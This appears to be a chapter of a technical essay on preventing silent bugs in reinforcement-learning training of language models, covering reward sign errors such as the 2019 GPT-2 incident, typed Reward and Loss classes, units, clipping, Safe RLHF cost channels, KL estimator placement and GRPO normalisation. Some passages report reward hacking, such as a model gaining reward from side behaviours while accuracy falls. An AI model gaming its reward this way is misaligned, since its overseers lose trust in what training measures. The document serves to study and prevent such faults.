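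The paper's main result is that 73% of those who received the advice fixed their code (8 of 11 cases). Programmers in the control group wrote 22 solutions that would have triggered a warning and made only one of them secure, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Overall, 50.7% of solutions were secure with the warnings and 26.9% without. The 26 people who finished with the changed library did two tasks each, so eight repairs are too few to explain the whole gap. The groups may have differed in other ways, since 90 of 115 people in the warning group and 34 of 62 in the control group dropped out. Only 5 of those 90 had seen a warning, so the warnings were not why most of them left.

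The warnings also applied to only 24 of the 44 insecure solutions that the two groups wrote. Some participants used an asymmetric method for a symmetric task, and the library could not warn them because it had no information about the task. Gorski and colleagues tested only a first encounter with the message and left its effect after weeks of use to later work. Russell mentions that kernel programmers already suffer from "warning fatigue" because their tools produce so many warnings.

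### Removing a whole class of mistakes

The best evidence from everyday work at a large company comes from Google and concerns injection, a mistake in which a program treats text from a stranger as code. If a website displays a user's profile text unchanged and the text contains a script, the script runs in the browser of everyone who views the profile. Developers can prevent this by "escaping" the text, which makes the browser display the script instead of running it. In a large program, however, it is hard to know whether other code has already escaped a given string.

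*Safe Coding* (Kern, 2025) traces such flaws to implicit preconditions, which are conditions that must hold for a call to be safe but do not appear in the call itself. Developers break them without knowing it, and Kern reports that neither education nor searching for bugs afterwards has reduced the flaws enough. GRPO implicitly requires that a larger reward mean a better answer, and the quick-start example broke this precondition.

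Google turned the precondition into a type. Its web libraries treat every ordinary string as untrusted and escape it automatically. Only a value of the type SafeHtml can go into a page unchanged. Security specialists review the small amount of code that is allowed to create such values, for instance after removing all scripts from a text. An automatic check rejects any program that calls the browser's unsafe functions directly. A reviewer can then concentrate on a few files instead of following every string through the application.

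One large Google application had 31 reported script-injection bugs in 2012. It switched to this system in early 2013, and developers filed four such bugs in the year to mid-2014. A second application switched only partly, and its count fell from 21 to nine. Google's engineers regard these two cases as anecdotal, because the size of the code and the training of developers may also have changed. Later figures also show a decline. Around 2014, a single complex application such as Gmail tended to have tens of these bugs a year. Ten years later, the total for all applications built on the new frameworks was in the low single digits. A small team maintains the libraries for many thousands of developers. *Safe Coding* reports that the approach has nearly eliminated both script injection and the equivalent flaw in database queries.

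Google (2024) reports that memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not touch, fell from 76% to 24% of Android's vulnerabilities over six years, as developers wrote more of the new code in languages that rule out most such errors. These figures are shares of all vulnerabilities, so on their own they do not show how far the number of memory errors fell.

These successes depended not only on types but also on Google's ability to make the automatic checks compulsory for all its developers and to have specialists review the exceptions. The guarantee also depends on the quality of that review, because an error in the code that creates SafeHtml values could label unsafe HTML as safe everywhere those values are used. A small research team that trains models with notebooks and borrowed scripts has neither compulsory checks nor reviewers.

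### What ordinary types catch

Google's types target one particular mistake. The evidence is weaker for static types in general, which a tool checks before the program runs. *To Type or Not to Type* (Gao, Bird and Barr, 2017) tested two type checkers on 400 bugs that JavaScript projects had already fixed, after adding type annotations to the faulty code. Each checker would have caught 15% of the bugs. All of these bugs had reached the projects' public code, so the figure leaves out mistakes that a type checker would have caught while the programmer was still writing the code.

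In an experiment by Hanenberg (2010), 49 people spent about 27 hours each writing a parser, a program that analyses the structure of text. Static types made no measurable difference to their development time. A later experiment by Hanenberg and colleagues (2014) found that types helped people work with undocumented code and fix type errors. It found no such benefit for fixing semantic errors, in which a valid program does the wrong thing. A reversed reward is a semantic error. A type can expose it only if it carries more meaning than "number", much as units of measure distinguish metres from feet.

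*Demystifying and Detecting Misuses of Deep Learning APIs* (Wei, Harzevili and colleagues, 2024) examined 4,224 code changes from popular projects that use TensorFlow or PyTorch, the two main deep-learning frameworks, and identified 891 misuses. Of the 291 misuses used to test automatic detection, an existing detector made for conventional software found none, and a tool the researchers built on ChatGPT found 48, or about 16%. Like other bug collections, this one probably underrepresents silent faults.

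### How far the evidence applies to training

Egele and colleagues assume that there are right and wrong ways to use encryption. For ECB, they can cite a theorem showing that encryption cannot meet the standard definition of secrecy if it always turns the same message into the same output. A library's developers can block ECB for that reason and expect the decision to still be right ten years later. But no theorem gives the correct strength of a KL penalty. If early versions of TRL had blocked GRPO with β = 0, they would have ruled out what is now the default.

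This difference also weakens the case for warnings. Gorski and colleagues could assume that their messages were never false alarms, because a weak cipher is weak even when a developer chooses it on purpose. A warning about a missing KL penalty would be a false alarm in many runs on mathematics problems with checkable answers. Engineers who saw it every day would learn to ignore it, even in the run on human preferences where it matters.

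Many parts of a training program do have right answers. Once an engineer has chosen a KL penalty, there is a correct formula for it, and a library that calculates something else has a bug. A trainer that maximises reward needs a function whose value rises as answers get better. If two settings contradict each other, at least one is wrong. The evidence from cryptography should therefore apply fairly well to these parts, which account for several of the silent faults described so far, including the reversed reward.

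In other cases only the developers know the right answer. Meyers observes that no list of valid dates can stop him from choosing 27 August when he means 27 July. Similarly, a library cannot determine whether an engineer wants to train on every assistant reply or only on the last one. It can require an explicit choice, as Egele and colleagues proposed for encryption modes, and record that choice where a colleague will see it. But every compulsory setting makes the library harder to use, and people in a hurry will copy the value from the nearest example. The example then works as a default, so the maintainers need to test it as carefully as the code.

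Runtime errors can also take longer to appear in machine learning than in cryptography. A call to an encryption function takes a fraction of a second, so the programmer sees a runtime error almost at once, but a training run can last days on expensive hardware. A level 5 check is therefore much more useful before the first training step than when the program saves the finished model.

Acar and colleagues found that general programming experience did not make code more secure. This gives little support to the idea that people who train models are experts and so need less protection than app developers. However, the participants were not specialists in cryptography, and a team that has trained many models may catch more of its own mistakes.

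Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment on training libraries. It would not be expensive, since participants would not need to train a model. Researchers could ask engineers to write a reward for completions close to 20 characters, give half of them TRL's present interface and the other half one that prompts them to specify whether higher or lower values are better, and count the reversed rewards in each group.

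## Types that fix the sign, unit and scale of a reward

The missing minus sign in Hugging Face's quick start did no known harm. A similar bug in a 2019 OpenAI experiment with human labellers trained the model to write the text that the labellers had been told to reject.

### The GPT-2 sign error

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a "positive and happy" way. Labellers from Scale AI picked the best of four continuations at a time. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and got good results with about 5,000 of them.

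Under their instructions, labellers had to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative and never choose it, even if it was cheerful. Labellers often disagreed about which continuation was the happiest. Two of them picked the same one 38% of the time, compared with 25% for random choices. The rule about explicit text left less room for disagreement, so it probably gave the reward model one of its clearest signals.

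The researchers refactored their code, reorganising it without intending to change what it does, and introduced a bug that flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. The model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, however innocent the passage it had to continue. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished.

OpenAI's blog post *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) calls the result "maximally bad output" and suggests a remedy modelled on Toyota's Andon cord, which any worker on an assembly line can pull to stop the line. With such a mechanism, any labeller who saw the text could have halted the training. The labellers had done their job properly, which made the outcome worse, because the more reliably a reward model recognises the worst text, the more reliably a reversed optimiser will produce it.

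### Why two flips did more damage than one

The trainer was meant to maximise the standard objective, which for a single reply is

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

where ρ is the reference model. Ziegler and colleagues write that flipping the reward would usually have produced incoherent text, and that the second flip prevented this. They do not print the faulty code. Their description makes sense if one flip applied to the whole of R and the other to the KL term inside it.

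The table works through the four combinations with invented numbers. Cheerful text scores 3, explicit text −3 and gibberish 0. Cheerful and explicit text are both fluent, and each has a KL divergence of 10 from the reference model. Gibberish has a divergence of 200 because the reference model would almost never write it. β is 0.1.

| Flips | What the trainer maximises | Cheerful | Explicit | Gibberish | Result |
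|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | r − βKL | **2** | −4 | −20 | Fluent and cheerful |
| Whole of R | −r + βKL | −2 | 4 | **20** | Gibberish |
| KL term only | r + βKL | 4 | −2 | **20** | Gibberish |
| Both | −r − βKL | −4 | **2** | −20 | Fluent and explicit |

With one flip, the trainer rewards the policy for moving away from normal language, and this reward soon outweighs everything else. Anyone who reads a sample will notice. Even models that the researchers trained with no KL penalty wrote strings like "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". With both flips, the KL penalty works correctly again and only the score has the wrong sign.

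The KL curve might not have revealed the bug either. The main sentiment runs used a controller that raised β when the divergence exceeded a target of 10 and lowered it when the divergence fell below the target. If the faulty run used this controller, its divergence would have settled near the target, as in a correct run. With a single flip, the controller would have raised β as the text got stranger, and the higher β would have pushed the policy away from the original model even faster.

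In today's libraries, users typically write the reward function and the library adds the KL penalty afterwards. A single missing minus sign in the user's function can therefore reverse r alone, so that the trainer maximises −r − βKL, the objective in the bottom row of the table.

Published formulas can also omit a minus sign. Ziegler and colleagues print the reward model's loss as the average log-probability of the labellers' choices, which needs a minus sign to be a loss. An engineer who minimised the formula as printed would train the reward model to prefer what the labellers rejected.

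### Separate types for rewards, costs and losses

All of these mistakes are possible because a program can add or subtract any two plain numbers, whatever they stand for. A library can instead give rewards, penalties and losses their own types. In this sketch, a Reward is something to increase, a Cost is a harm or penalty to reduce, and a Loss is the only type the optimiser should accept.

```python
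from dataclasses import dataclass
from typing import Self

@dataclass(frozen=True)
class Quantity:
    value: float

    def __add__(self, other: Self) -> Self:
        if type(other) is not type(self):
            return NotImplemented
        return type(self)(self.value + other.value)

class Loss(Quantity):        # lower is better
    pass

class Cost(Quantity):        # lower is better
    pass

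class Reward(Quantity):      # higher is better
    def minus_cost(self, cost: Cost, weight: float) -> "Reward":
        if type(cost) is not Cost or weight < 0:
            raise TypeError("needs a Cost and a weight of 0 or more")
        return Reward(self.value - weight * cost.value)

    def to_loss(self) -> Loss:
        return Loss(-self.value)

score = Reward(3.0)
drift = Cost(10.0)                           # KL divergence
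total = score.minus_cost(drift, weight=0.1)  # Reward(value=2.0)
loss = total.to_loss()                       # Loss(value=-2.0)

score + loss                                 # TypeError
-score                                       # TypeError
```

A programmer can add two Rewards but not a Reward and a Loss. None of the classes defines the minus operator, so a stray minus sign stops the program. Only `to_loss` turns a Reward into a Loss, and calling it twice raises an error because a Loss has no such method. `minus_cost` rejects negative weights because they would turn a penalty into a bonus.

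These classes would catch many sign errors that a refactor can introduce, such as a minus sign that ends up in two places. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether they would have caught the GPT-2 bug, since the faulty lines are not public. They would have missed it if the refactor had changed the body of `to_loss`, because every type would still have matched. The classes still help because they keep all the sign changes in two short methods, which a reviewer can check and a test can cover. Google gained the same advantage by letting only a few reviewed files create SafeHtml values.

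The classes are also less convenient than plain numbers. Python's built-in `sum` starts from an ordinary 0, so it fails on a list of Rewards unless the caller supplies a starting value. A real trainer would store whole arrays in `value`. A programmer can always bypass the types by writing `-score.value`, so a team that relies on them needs an automatic check that forbids reading `value` outside the library.

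When rewards are plain numbers, a missing score can also look like a score of zero. In a pilot for *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a reward function did not receive the instruction it was supposed to check, so it returned zero every time, and the run became a different experiment without raising an error. The trainer now will not start if the data contains no examples with such instructions, and after training it checks that some of them reached the reward function. A Reward type could prevent part of this problem by representing "not scored" as something other than a number.

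### What Python checks, and when

Reward and Loss hold the same data and differ only in name and purpose. Nominal typing distinguishes types by name. Structural typing accepts any object with the right contents, so a function that requires only a number called "value" would accept a Loss as well as a Reward. Python supports both kinds, according to its *typing* documentation.

Python's NewType also gives an existing type a second name with almost no slowdown, but it is too weak for this purpose. Python's *Type aliases* specification shows that a NewType value turns back into its base type in arithmetic, so adding 1 to a `UserId` gives an ordinary integer. If Reward and Loss were NewTypes based on `float`, their sum would be a valid `float`. A type checker would report an error only if the program passed that sum to a function that requires a Reward.

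Python does not check an annotation such as `cost: Cost` in a function's first line when the program runs, though many programmers think it does. Annotations are for separate tools, mainly type checkers that read the code beforehand, so `minus_cost` contains its own check. Type checkers also differ in how they treat functions without annotations. In an example from PyTorch, one such function returns the number 1, and the program adds a word to it. The established checker mypy accepts this, while the newer Pyrefly reports an error.

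Annotations can also describe the shape of an array, which helps because mismatched shapes do not always cause an error. For example, a reward model might predict scores for four replies, with the correct scores stored in a list of length four and the predictions in a 4 × 1 array. When the code subtracts one from the other, PyTorch expands both and returns a 4 × 4 grid of the differences between every prediction and every correct score. If the loss is the average squared difference over this grid, the best prediction for every reply is the average correct score. The reward model then learns to give a refusal and a harmful answer the same score, while its loss falls smoothly to a plateau.

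To prevent this, a programmer can use the jaxtyping library to annotate both arguments as `Float[Tensor, "batch"]`, meaning a list of decimal numbers with one axis called "batch" (*Getting started*). The library then compares axes with the same name across all arguments, so the column of predictions would cause an error (*Array annotations*). The checks need a second package, such as beartype or typeguard, and somebody has to switch them on. *Runtime type checking* shows how to do this for one function, a whole program or only during tests. In programs that JAX compiles, the checks run once, before compilation, and don't slow down training.

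The safeguard can itself fail silently. jaxtyping's *FAQ* warns that the library skips annotations in data classes without a message if they are written as quoted text, which Python allows. A common import line turns every annotation in a file into quoted text, so it can disable these checks for all the file's data classes.

Run-time checks may also catch a trivial shape mismatch only after heavy computation, as *Compile-Time Tensor Shape Checking via Staged Shape-Dependent Types* (2026) notes. Until recently, static checkers could do little about shapes. Pyrefly's *Tensor Shapes* now offers experimental checking for NumPy, JAX and PyTorch before the program runs, but in its default mode Pyrefly does not show shape errors until the user adds a configuration.

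| Mistake | Type checker, before the run | Python, during the run |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a Reward to a Loss, as separate classes | Reports it | Stops with an error |
| Adding a Reward to a Loss, both made with NewType | Accepts the sum as an ordinary number | Continues |
| Passing a Loss to a function annotated for a Reward | Reports it | Continues, unless the function or an extra tool checks |
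| Using a Loss as a Reward in code without annotations | Usually misses it | Continues |
| Subtracting a column from a list | Pyrefly may report it | Continues, unless jaxtyping's checks are on |
| Entering a label backwards | Misses it | Continues |

### Units of measure

NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999 because of a unit error. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the spacecraft regularly fired small thrusters on its way to Mars, and a program on the ground wrote the effect of each firing to a file. The specification required newton-seconds, but the program wrote pound-force seconds, so navigators worked with values too small by a factor of 4.45.

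Each error was small, but the thrusters fired 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators had expected. The spacecraft should have passed Mars at a height of 226 kilometres but came within about 57, and it could not have survived below 80. Engineers had noticed during the spring and summer that their measurements disagreed, but they reported this only informally.

In *Programming languages and dimensions*, Kennedy (1996) designed a type system that prevents unit errors within a program. Every number has a unit. Multiplying two numbers multiplies their units, and adding them requires the units to match. He proved that a program that passes the type checker cannot make a unit error when it runs. Microsoft later built the idea into its language F#. If a programmer adds a height to an acceleration, the compiler rejects the program and reports the two units. Microsoft's *Units of Measure in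 F#* argues that this checking would in all likelihood have saved the orbiter.

A compiler's unit checks may not cover the files that a program reads and writes. According to Microsoft's *Units of Measure (F#)*, the compiler uses the units and then discards them, so they do not exist while the program runs. When one program writes bare numbers to a file, a second program that reads them has to assume their units. Rewards are often passed between programs this way, as a column in a dataset or a reply from a grader on another computer. For types to protect these rewards, the file or message must record what the number measures and whether higher is better.

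Units also explain a common mistake with the KL penalty, which is to change the scale of the reward without changing β. The KL divergence is a pure number, so in r − β·KL the coefficient β must have the same unit as the reward. In the earlier example with β = 1, the best policy refused a dangerous request about 23% of the time. If a colleague changes the grader to award 10 points for a refusal instead of 1 and leaves β unchanged, that figure rises above 99.9%, because the penalty is now ten times weaker relative to the reward. Ziegler and colleagues avoided this by rescaling the reward model each time so that its scores had an average of 0 and a variance of 1 on the original model's outputs.

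The effect of each weight in a sum of rewards also depends on the reward's units. *Bootstrapped Mixed Rewards for RL Post-Training* (2025) combines a reward for solving logic puzzles with one for filling in the solution in a sensible order, and gets its best results with weights of 0.99 and 0.01. If the first reward ran from 0 to 1 and the second from 0 to 100, these weights would make the two almost equally important. The paper therefore divides each reward by its typical size before training, though it notes that these fixed scales may become wrong as the model improves.

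However, checking units does not catch sign errors. Minus five metres is still in metres, and F# lets a programmer negate any quantity. A library therefore needs separate types for Reward and Loss even if it also checks units.

### Clipping and rescaling

A trainer that changes the scale of rewards can also change which behaviour is best. Many trainers, including the standard PPO code, clip rewards to a fixed range so that a single extreme value cannot dominate an update. *Can LLMs Guide Their Own Exploration?* (2025), for example, adjusts rewards of 1 and −1 to encourage varied answers, then clips the result to between −3 and 3 to limit the effect of the adjustment.

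Clipping rewards is dangerous when the extreme values are the ones that matter. Suppose an agent can do a job on a company's computers in two ways. The first interrupts somebody's work in 30% of attempts, and the designers penalise each interruption with a reward of −10. The second destroys customer records in 10% of attempts, and they penalise that with −100.

| Method | Average without clipping | Average with a limit of −10 |
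|---|---|---|
| Interrupts work in 30% of attempts | 0.3 × (−10) = **−3** | 0.3 × (−10) = −3 |
| Destroys records in 10% of attempts | 0.1 × (−100) = −10 | 0.1 × (−10) = **−1** |

The first method scores higher without clipping. Clipping makes the penalty for destroying the records no larger than the penalty for an interruption, so the second method then scores higher because it does harm less often. The reward function still contains the designers' penalties, and any reviewer would find them correct.

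*ReviewGuard* (2026) shows that a sound argument for clipping can leave out such effects. It trains a model to rate scientific papers by their later impact. Apart from a bonus for spotting influential papers, the reward is 10 minus 1.8 times the error. This reward can fall to about −6.2, but the trainer raises anything below 1 to 1. The paper argues that this leaves the best policy unchanged, because a model that predicts well earns nearly 10 and its reward is never clipped.

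That is true for a model that can predict every paper's impact. If the model cannot predict whether a paper deserves a 1 or a 10, and both are equally likely, a rating of 5.5 gets a reward of 1.9 either way. A rating of 10 gets either 10 or −6.2, which also averages 1.9. Clipping raises the −6.2 to 1, so the average reward for guessing 10 rises to 5.5, while the cautious rating still gets 1.9.

Other changes of scale are harmless. Subtracting the same number from every reward and dividing by the same positive number preserves the rewards' order and the ratios between their differences. *LLMs for High-Frequency Decision-Making* (2026) uses this kind of normalisation and argues that it leaves the best policy unchanged. If there is a KL penalty, it has to be rescaled as well. *REINFORCE++* (2025) does this by subtracting the penalty from the reward, then normalising the result over the whole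 batch. With batches of 1,024 or more completions, the mean and standard deviation barely change between batches, so all completions are shifted and scaled by nearly the same amounts. This is not true of GRPO, which normalises within each small group.

*Relational Parametricity and Units of Measure* (Kennedy, 1997) proves that a program with correct units behaves the same way whichever units its users choose. Clipping rewards at 10, with no unit, breaks this rule, because the result depends on whether the rewards are in points or tenths of a point. A language like F# would not let the programmer compare a reward with 10 until they wrote "10 points". This would make the limit visible, but it could still be wrong. Training software could also require designers to declare their largest and smallest rewards, and stop a run from starting if the clipping limits would make two different penalties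 equal.

### Separate channels for reward and cost

Combining helpfulness and harm into one number always fixes how much of one can offset the other. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) kept the two separate throughout training in *Safe RLHF*. Labellers ranked pairs of replies once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and marked each reply as safe or unsafe using 14 categories of harm. The researchers used these labels to train a reward model R for helpfulness and a cost model C for harm. The cost model should score harmful replies above zero and harmless ones below.

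The training objective is then to make the average reward as high as possible while the average cost, plus a safety margin d, stays at or below zero. The method turns this into

$$\min_\theta \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \big[-J_R(\theta) + \lambda\, J_C(\theta)\big]$$

where θ stands for the policy's parameters, J_R is the average reward and J_C the average cost plus d. The weight λ rises while the model is too harmful and falls once it is safe enough, so nobody has to guess the right price in advance. After three rounds of training on the model Alpaca-7B, human evaluators found the replies both more helpful and less harmful.

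A constraint on the average cost can still allow a gravely harmful reply. If 99 replies each have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 50, the average is −0.49, which satisfies the constraint when d is zero. Dai and colleagues would have preferred to limit the cost of every reply, but found this impractical to train and used the average instead.

In their helpfulness data, the reply marked as the winner is the better one, but in their harmlessness data it is the more harmful one, because the cost model must give that reply the higher score. An engineer who reuses code, assumes that the winner is always the better reply, and loads the safer reply into that slot will train a cost model that penalises safety. Fields called `more_harmful` and `less_harmful` would make this mistake much less likely.

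Hugging Face's GRPO trainer has no separate channel of this kind, so a user has to enter harm as a negative reward or give it a negative weight. A single sum is simpler and works with any number of graders, but a model can exploit it. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which the trainer rewarded correct answers and several other behaviours separately. At step 1,302 the total reward was still rising while accuracy fell, because the model gained reward from the other behaviours without getting more answers right. The proposed fix rewards those behaviours only when the answer is correct. Type checking would not have flagged the original design, since every term was a Reward.

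### Labels that are wrong from the start

Every typed program converts a bare number into a Reward at some point, and the library has to rely on the programmer's description of that number. Suppose a spreadsheet has a "safety" column in which 1 means very safe and 5 means very dangerous. An engineer who assumes the opposite writes `Reward(row["safety"])`. The program then consistently treats the number as something to increase, so the optimiser trains the model to behave dangerously.

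A learned reward model can get signs wrong even if every label is right. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows this with eight answers to one question. Two of the answers have features that the reward model values at 0.4 each, although their true value is −0.1. These two answers receive the highest advantages of the eight, so training makes them more probable, although their correct advantages would have been negative.

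In both cases the types match and the arithmetic is correct. To find a reversed column, somebody has to run the grader on examples whose correct ranking is already known, such as a plain refusal and a harmful answer to the same dangerous request, and see which scores higher.

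## Interfaces that accept a whole objective instead of its parts

Even when every reward has the right sign, unit and scale, training can optimise the wrong thing. A trainer uses an objective only through its gradient, which several pieces of code calculate together. Many libraries let the user choose these pieces separately. Each piece may be correct and well tested, yet some combinations produce a gradient that doesn't match the intended objective. The best-studied case is the KL penalty.

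### Two estimators and two places to put them

Libraries estimate the KL divergence from the tokens that the policy happens to produce, because the exact value would require adding up every possible reply. For a sampled token y, let w = π_ref(y)/π(y), the reference model's probability divided by the policy's. Two estimators are common:

$$K_1 = -\log w \qquad\qquad K_3 = w - 1 - \log w$$

K1 and K3 both average to the KL divergence, because w averages exactly 1 over the policy's own samples. K1 can be negative for a single token, but K3 never is. K3 also usually varies less from sample to sample, so many engineers prefer it.

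A library can subtract β times the estimate from the reward, treating it as a plain number, and let the reinforcement-learning method compute the gradient. Alternatively, it can add β times the estimate to the loss and differentiate the result automatically. According to Lambert, PPO traditionally puts the estimate in the reward and GRPO puts it in the loss.

All four combinations would appear in a research paper as the same objective, reward minus β times the KL divergence, but only using K1 in the reward gives the correct gradient.

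### How a penalty can appear in the log and do nothing

Changing the policy's parameters affects the average of an estimate k in two ways. It changes which tokens the policy produces, and it changes the value of k for each token. The gradient of the average therefore has two parts:

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}[k] = \mathbb{E}\big[k\,\nabla \log \pi(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla k\big]$$

A penalty in the reward produces only the first part. A penalty in the loss produces only the second, because automatic differentiation treats the sampled tokens as fixed.

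For K1, the second part is zero. The reference model is frozen, so the gradient of K1 is just ∇ log π(y), and its average is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,\frac{\nabla \pi(y)}{\pi(y)} = \nabla \sum_y \pi(y) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

K1 in the loss therefore adds noise to the training steps but, on average, does not pull the model towards the reference model. K1 in the reward is correct for the same reason, since the first part is then the whole gradient.

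Neither the log nor the configuration file would show the problem. K1 is a sound measurement, so the logged divergence is accurate, and the configured β is positive. An engineer who saw the divergence climb would probably raise β, which would only add more noise.

An example with a single token shows all four combinations. A model answers "yes" or "no", and its probability of "yes" is σ(a), where a is its only parameter. That probability is currently 0.8, and the reference model's is 0.5.

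| | "Yes" | "No" | Average over the policy's samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's probability | 0.8 | 0.2 | |
| K1 | 0.47 | −0.92 | 0.19 |
| K3 | 0.095 | 0.58 | 0.19 |
| Gradient of log π | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0 |

The optimiser moves a in the opposite direction to the penalty's gradient. A positive gradient thus brings the probability of "yes" back towards 0.5.

| Combination | Calculation | Gradient |
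|---|---|---|
| Exact KL divergence | 0.8 × 0.2 × (0.47 + 0.92) | 0.22 |
| K1 in the reward | 0.8 × 0.47 × 0.2 + 0.2 × (−0.92) × (−0.8) | 0.22 |
| K1 in the loss | 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × (−0.8) | 0 |
| K3 in the loss | 0.8 × 0.375 × 0.2 + 0.2 × (−1.5) × (−0.8) | 0.30 |
| K3 in the reward | 0.8 × 0.095 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.58 × (−0.8) | −0.08 |

Putting K3 in the reward pushes the policy away from the reference model. K1 subtracts 0.47 from the reward for "yes", which the policy overuses, and adds 0.92 for "no", which it neglects. K3 penalizes both tokens, but penalizes "no" six times as much, so the policy learns to avoid "no" even more. In this example, K3 has this effect at every probability except 0.5, and on its own it would drive the policy to give the same answer every time. The logged average penalty would be 0.19 for all four combinations.

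K3 in the loss pulls in the right direction but with the wrong strength. Its gradient belongs to KL(π_ref‖π), the divergence with the two models swapped, as Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show. Both divergences are zero when the models agree, but they strike different balances with the reward. With the swapped one, the best policy is

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\lambda - r(y)}$$

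where λ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The difference can be large. The earlier model refuses a dangerous request 10% of the time before training and earns a reward of 1 for refusing. With β = 0.1, the intended objective leads to a policy that complies about once in 2,400 requests, while the swapped divergence leads to one that complies about once in 11. With β = 1, the swapped divergence makes the policy refuse too often, 32% of the time instead of 23%.

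### What happened in training runs

Tang and Munos first tested the gradients on a toy problem with 100 possible outputs. With K1 in the loss, the divergence grew when it was supposed to shrink. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 7,500 competition mathematics questions. At every value of β, putting K1 in the loss moved the model further from the reference than the other methods did for the same reward.

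K3 in the loss performed about as well as the correct gradient in this experiment, at β = 0.001. Tang and Munos suggest that the policy stayed so close to the reference model that the two divergences were nearly equal. Another experiment trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate one with 70 billion parameters, so the two models started far apart. The correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while K3 in the loss made little progress.

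They also found that K3's effect on training, when it is used in the loss, comes entirely from the term w − 1, which is meant to reduce noise. If a programmer deleted that term to simplify the code, the estimate would still be right on average, but the penalty would stop working.

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested all four combinations more systematically. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same mathematics questions with β set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.

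| Combination | Gradient | Result |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Zero on average | Llama unstable at every β except 0.1; Qwen stable at 0.05 and unstable at 1 |
| K3 in the reward | Biased | Both models collapsed partly or completely at every β |
| K3 in the loss | Biased | Stable |

The paper's text and one of its captions disagree about how Qwen behaved with K1 in the loss at the two middle values.

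K3 in the loss, the form that GRPO made popular, is the main example of a wrong gradient that doesn't ruin training. It never collapsed in these runs, which Shah and colleagues explain by the swapped divergence still pulling each token towards the reference model. But it performed worse than K1 in the reward. At β = 0.05, K1's average relative gains over it were 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions for Qwen, and 16% and 4% for Llama.

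On these tasks, a weaker penalty generally gave higher scores, and in a further experiment on predicting what code does, training with no penalty scored best. The scores do not measure how well each combination preserves a model's safety training, so an engineer who wants the penalty to preserve refusals needs to measure refusals separately.

The theory so far assumes that the current policy generated the replies it learns from. To save time, large training systems often let an older copy of the policy generate replies while the newer one trains, and then none of the four combinations has exactly the right gradient. Shah and colleagues tested this case on arithmetic puzzles with another Qwen model and a β of only 0.005. Training stayed stable with K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss, but not with K1 in the loss, K3 in the reward or no penalty.

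### What the libraries ask of their users

Shah and colleagues recommend K1 in the reward and list how to get it in three libraries:

| Library | Place | Estimator |
|---|---|---|
| verl | Set `use_kl_in_reward` to true | Set `kl_penalty` to "kl" |
| OpenRLHF | Leave `use_kl_loss` unset | Set `kl_estimator` to "k1" |
| SkyRL | Set `use_kl_in_reward` to true | Set `kl_estimator_type` to "k1" |

In each case, the user has to set two separate options correctly, and the same estimator is called "kl" in one library and "k1" in the others. A fourth library, Prime-RL, seems to have removed the option to include a KL penalty in the loss, which rules out two of the four combinations.

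In mid-2025, Tang and Munos named Hugging Face's TRL among the projects that the problem might affect. TRL's GRPO trainer now sets the penalty coefficient β to zero by default, so the problem can affect only users who turn the penalty on. The November 2026 version of Lambert's textbook still describes a penalty in the loss as the standard form of GRPO.

Researchers also disagree about whether K3 in the loss is a mistake. Tang and Munos call it a bug, but they mention that Zhang and colleagues, who noticed the same swap at about the same time, discussed it as one possible design. The terminology is unsettled too. Tang and Munos call KL(π_ref‖π) the "reverse" divergence, while Shah and colleagues call it the "forward" one, so a setting named `reverse_kl` would mean opposite things to readers of the two papers.

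### Averages that change the objective in GRPO

GRPO also contains two divisions that look like harmless bookkeeping. Leaving out clipping and the KL penalty, the quantity it maximises for a group of G completions has the gradient

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t} A_i\,\nabla \log \pi(y_{i,t}) \qquad\text{with}\qquad A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where |y_i| is the number of tokens in completion i. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, showed that dividing by the length and dividing by the standard deviation both bias training.

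Suppose two wrong answers each have an advantage of −1, but one has 100 tokens and the other has 1,000. GRPO spreads the same total penalty over each answer, so each token of the long answer gets a tenth of the penalty that each token of the short one gets. Training therefore favors longer wrong answers. Among correct answers it favors shorter ones, because their tokens are reinforced more strongly.

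Lambert describes three ways to average the loss. Applied to these two answers, they give each token the following weight:

| Rule | Token in the short answer | Token in the long answer |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO: divide by each answer's own length | 0.0050 | 0.0005 |
| DAPO, a later variant: divide by all tokens in the batch | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |
| Dr. GRPO: divide by a fixed maximum length, here 1,000 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |

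Liu and colleagues argue that the bias from the length division may partly explain why the answers from DeepSeek's R1-Zero model grew steadily longer during training with GRPO. Many researchers took the longer answers as a sign that the model was learning to reason. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) supports Liu and colleagues with a simpler training method, which produced longer outputs when it learned from both right and wrong answers than when it learned only from right ones.

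Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in all the popular open-source PPO implementations they checked, although PPO's formula does not contain it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining code, which packs text into blocks of equal length, so that dividing by the length gives every token the same weight. The division is correct there but introduces a bias when lengths differ.

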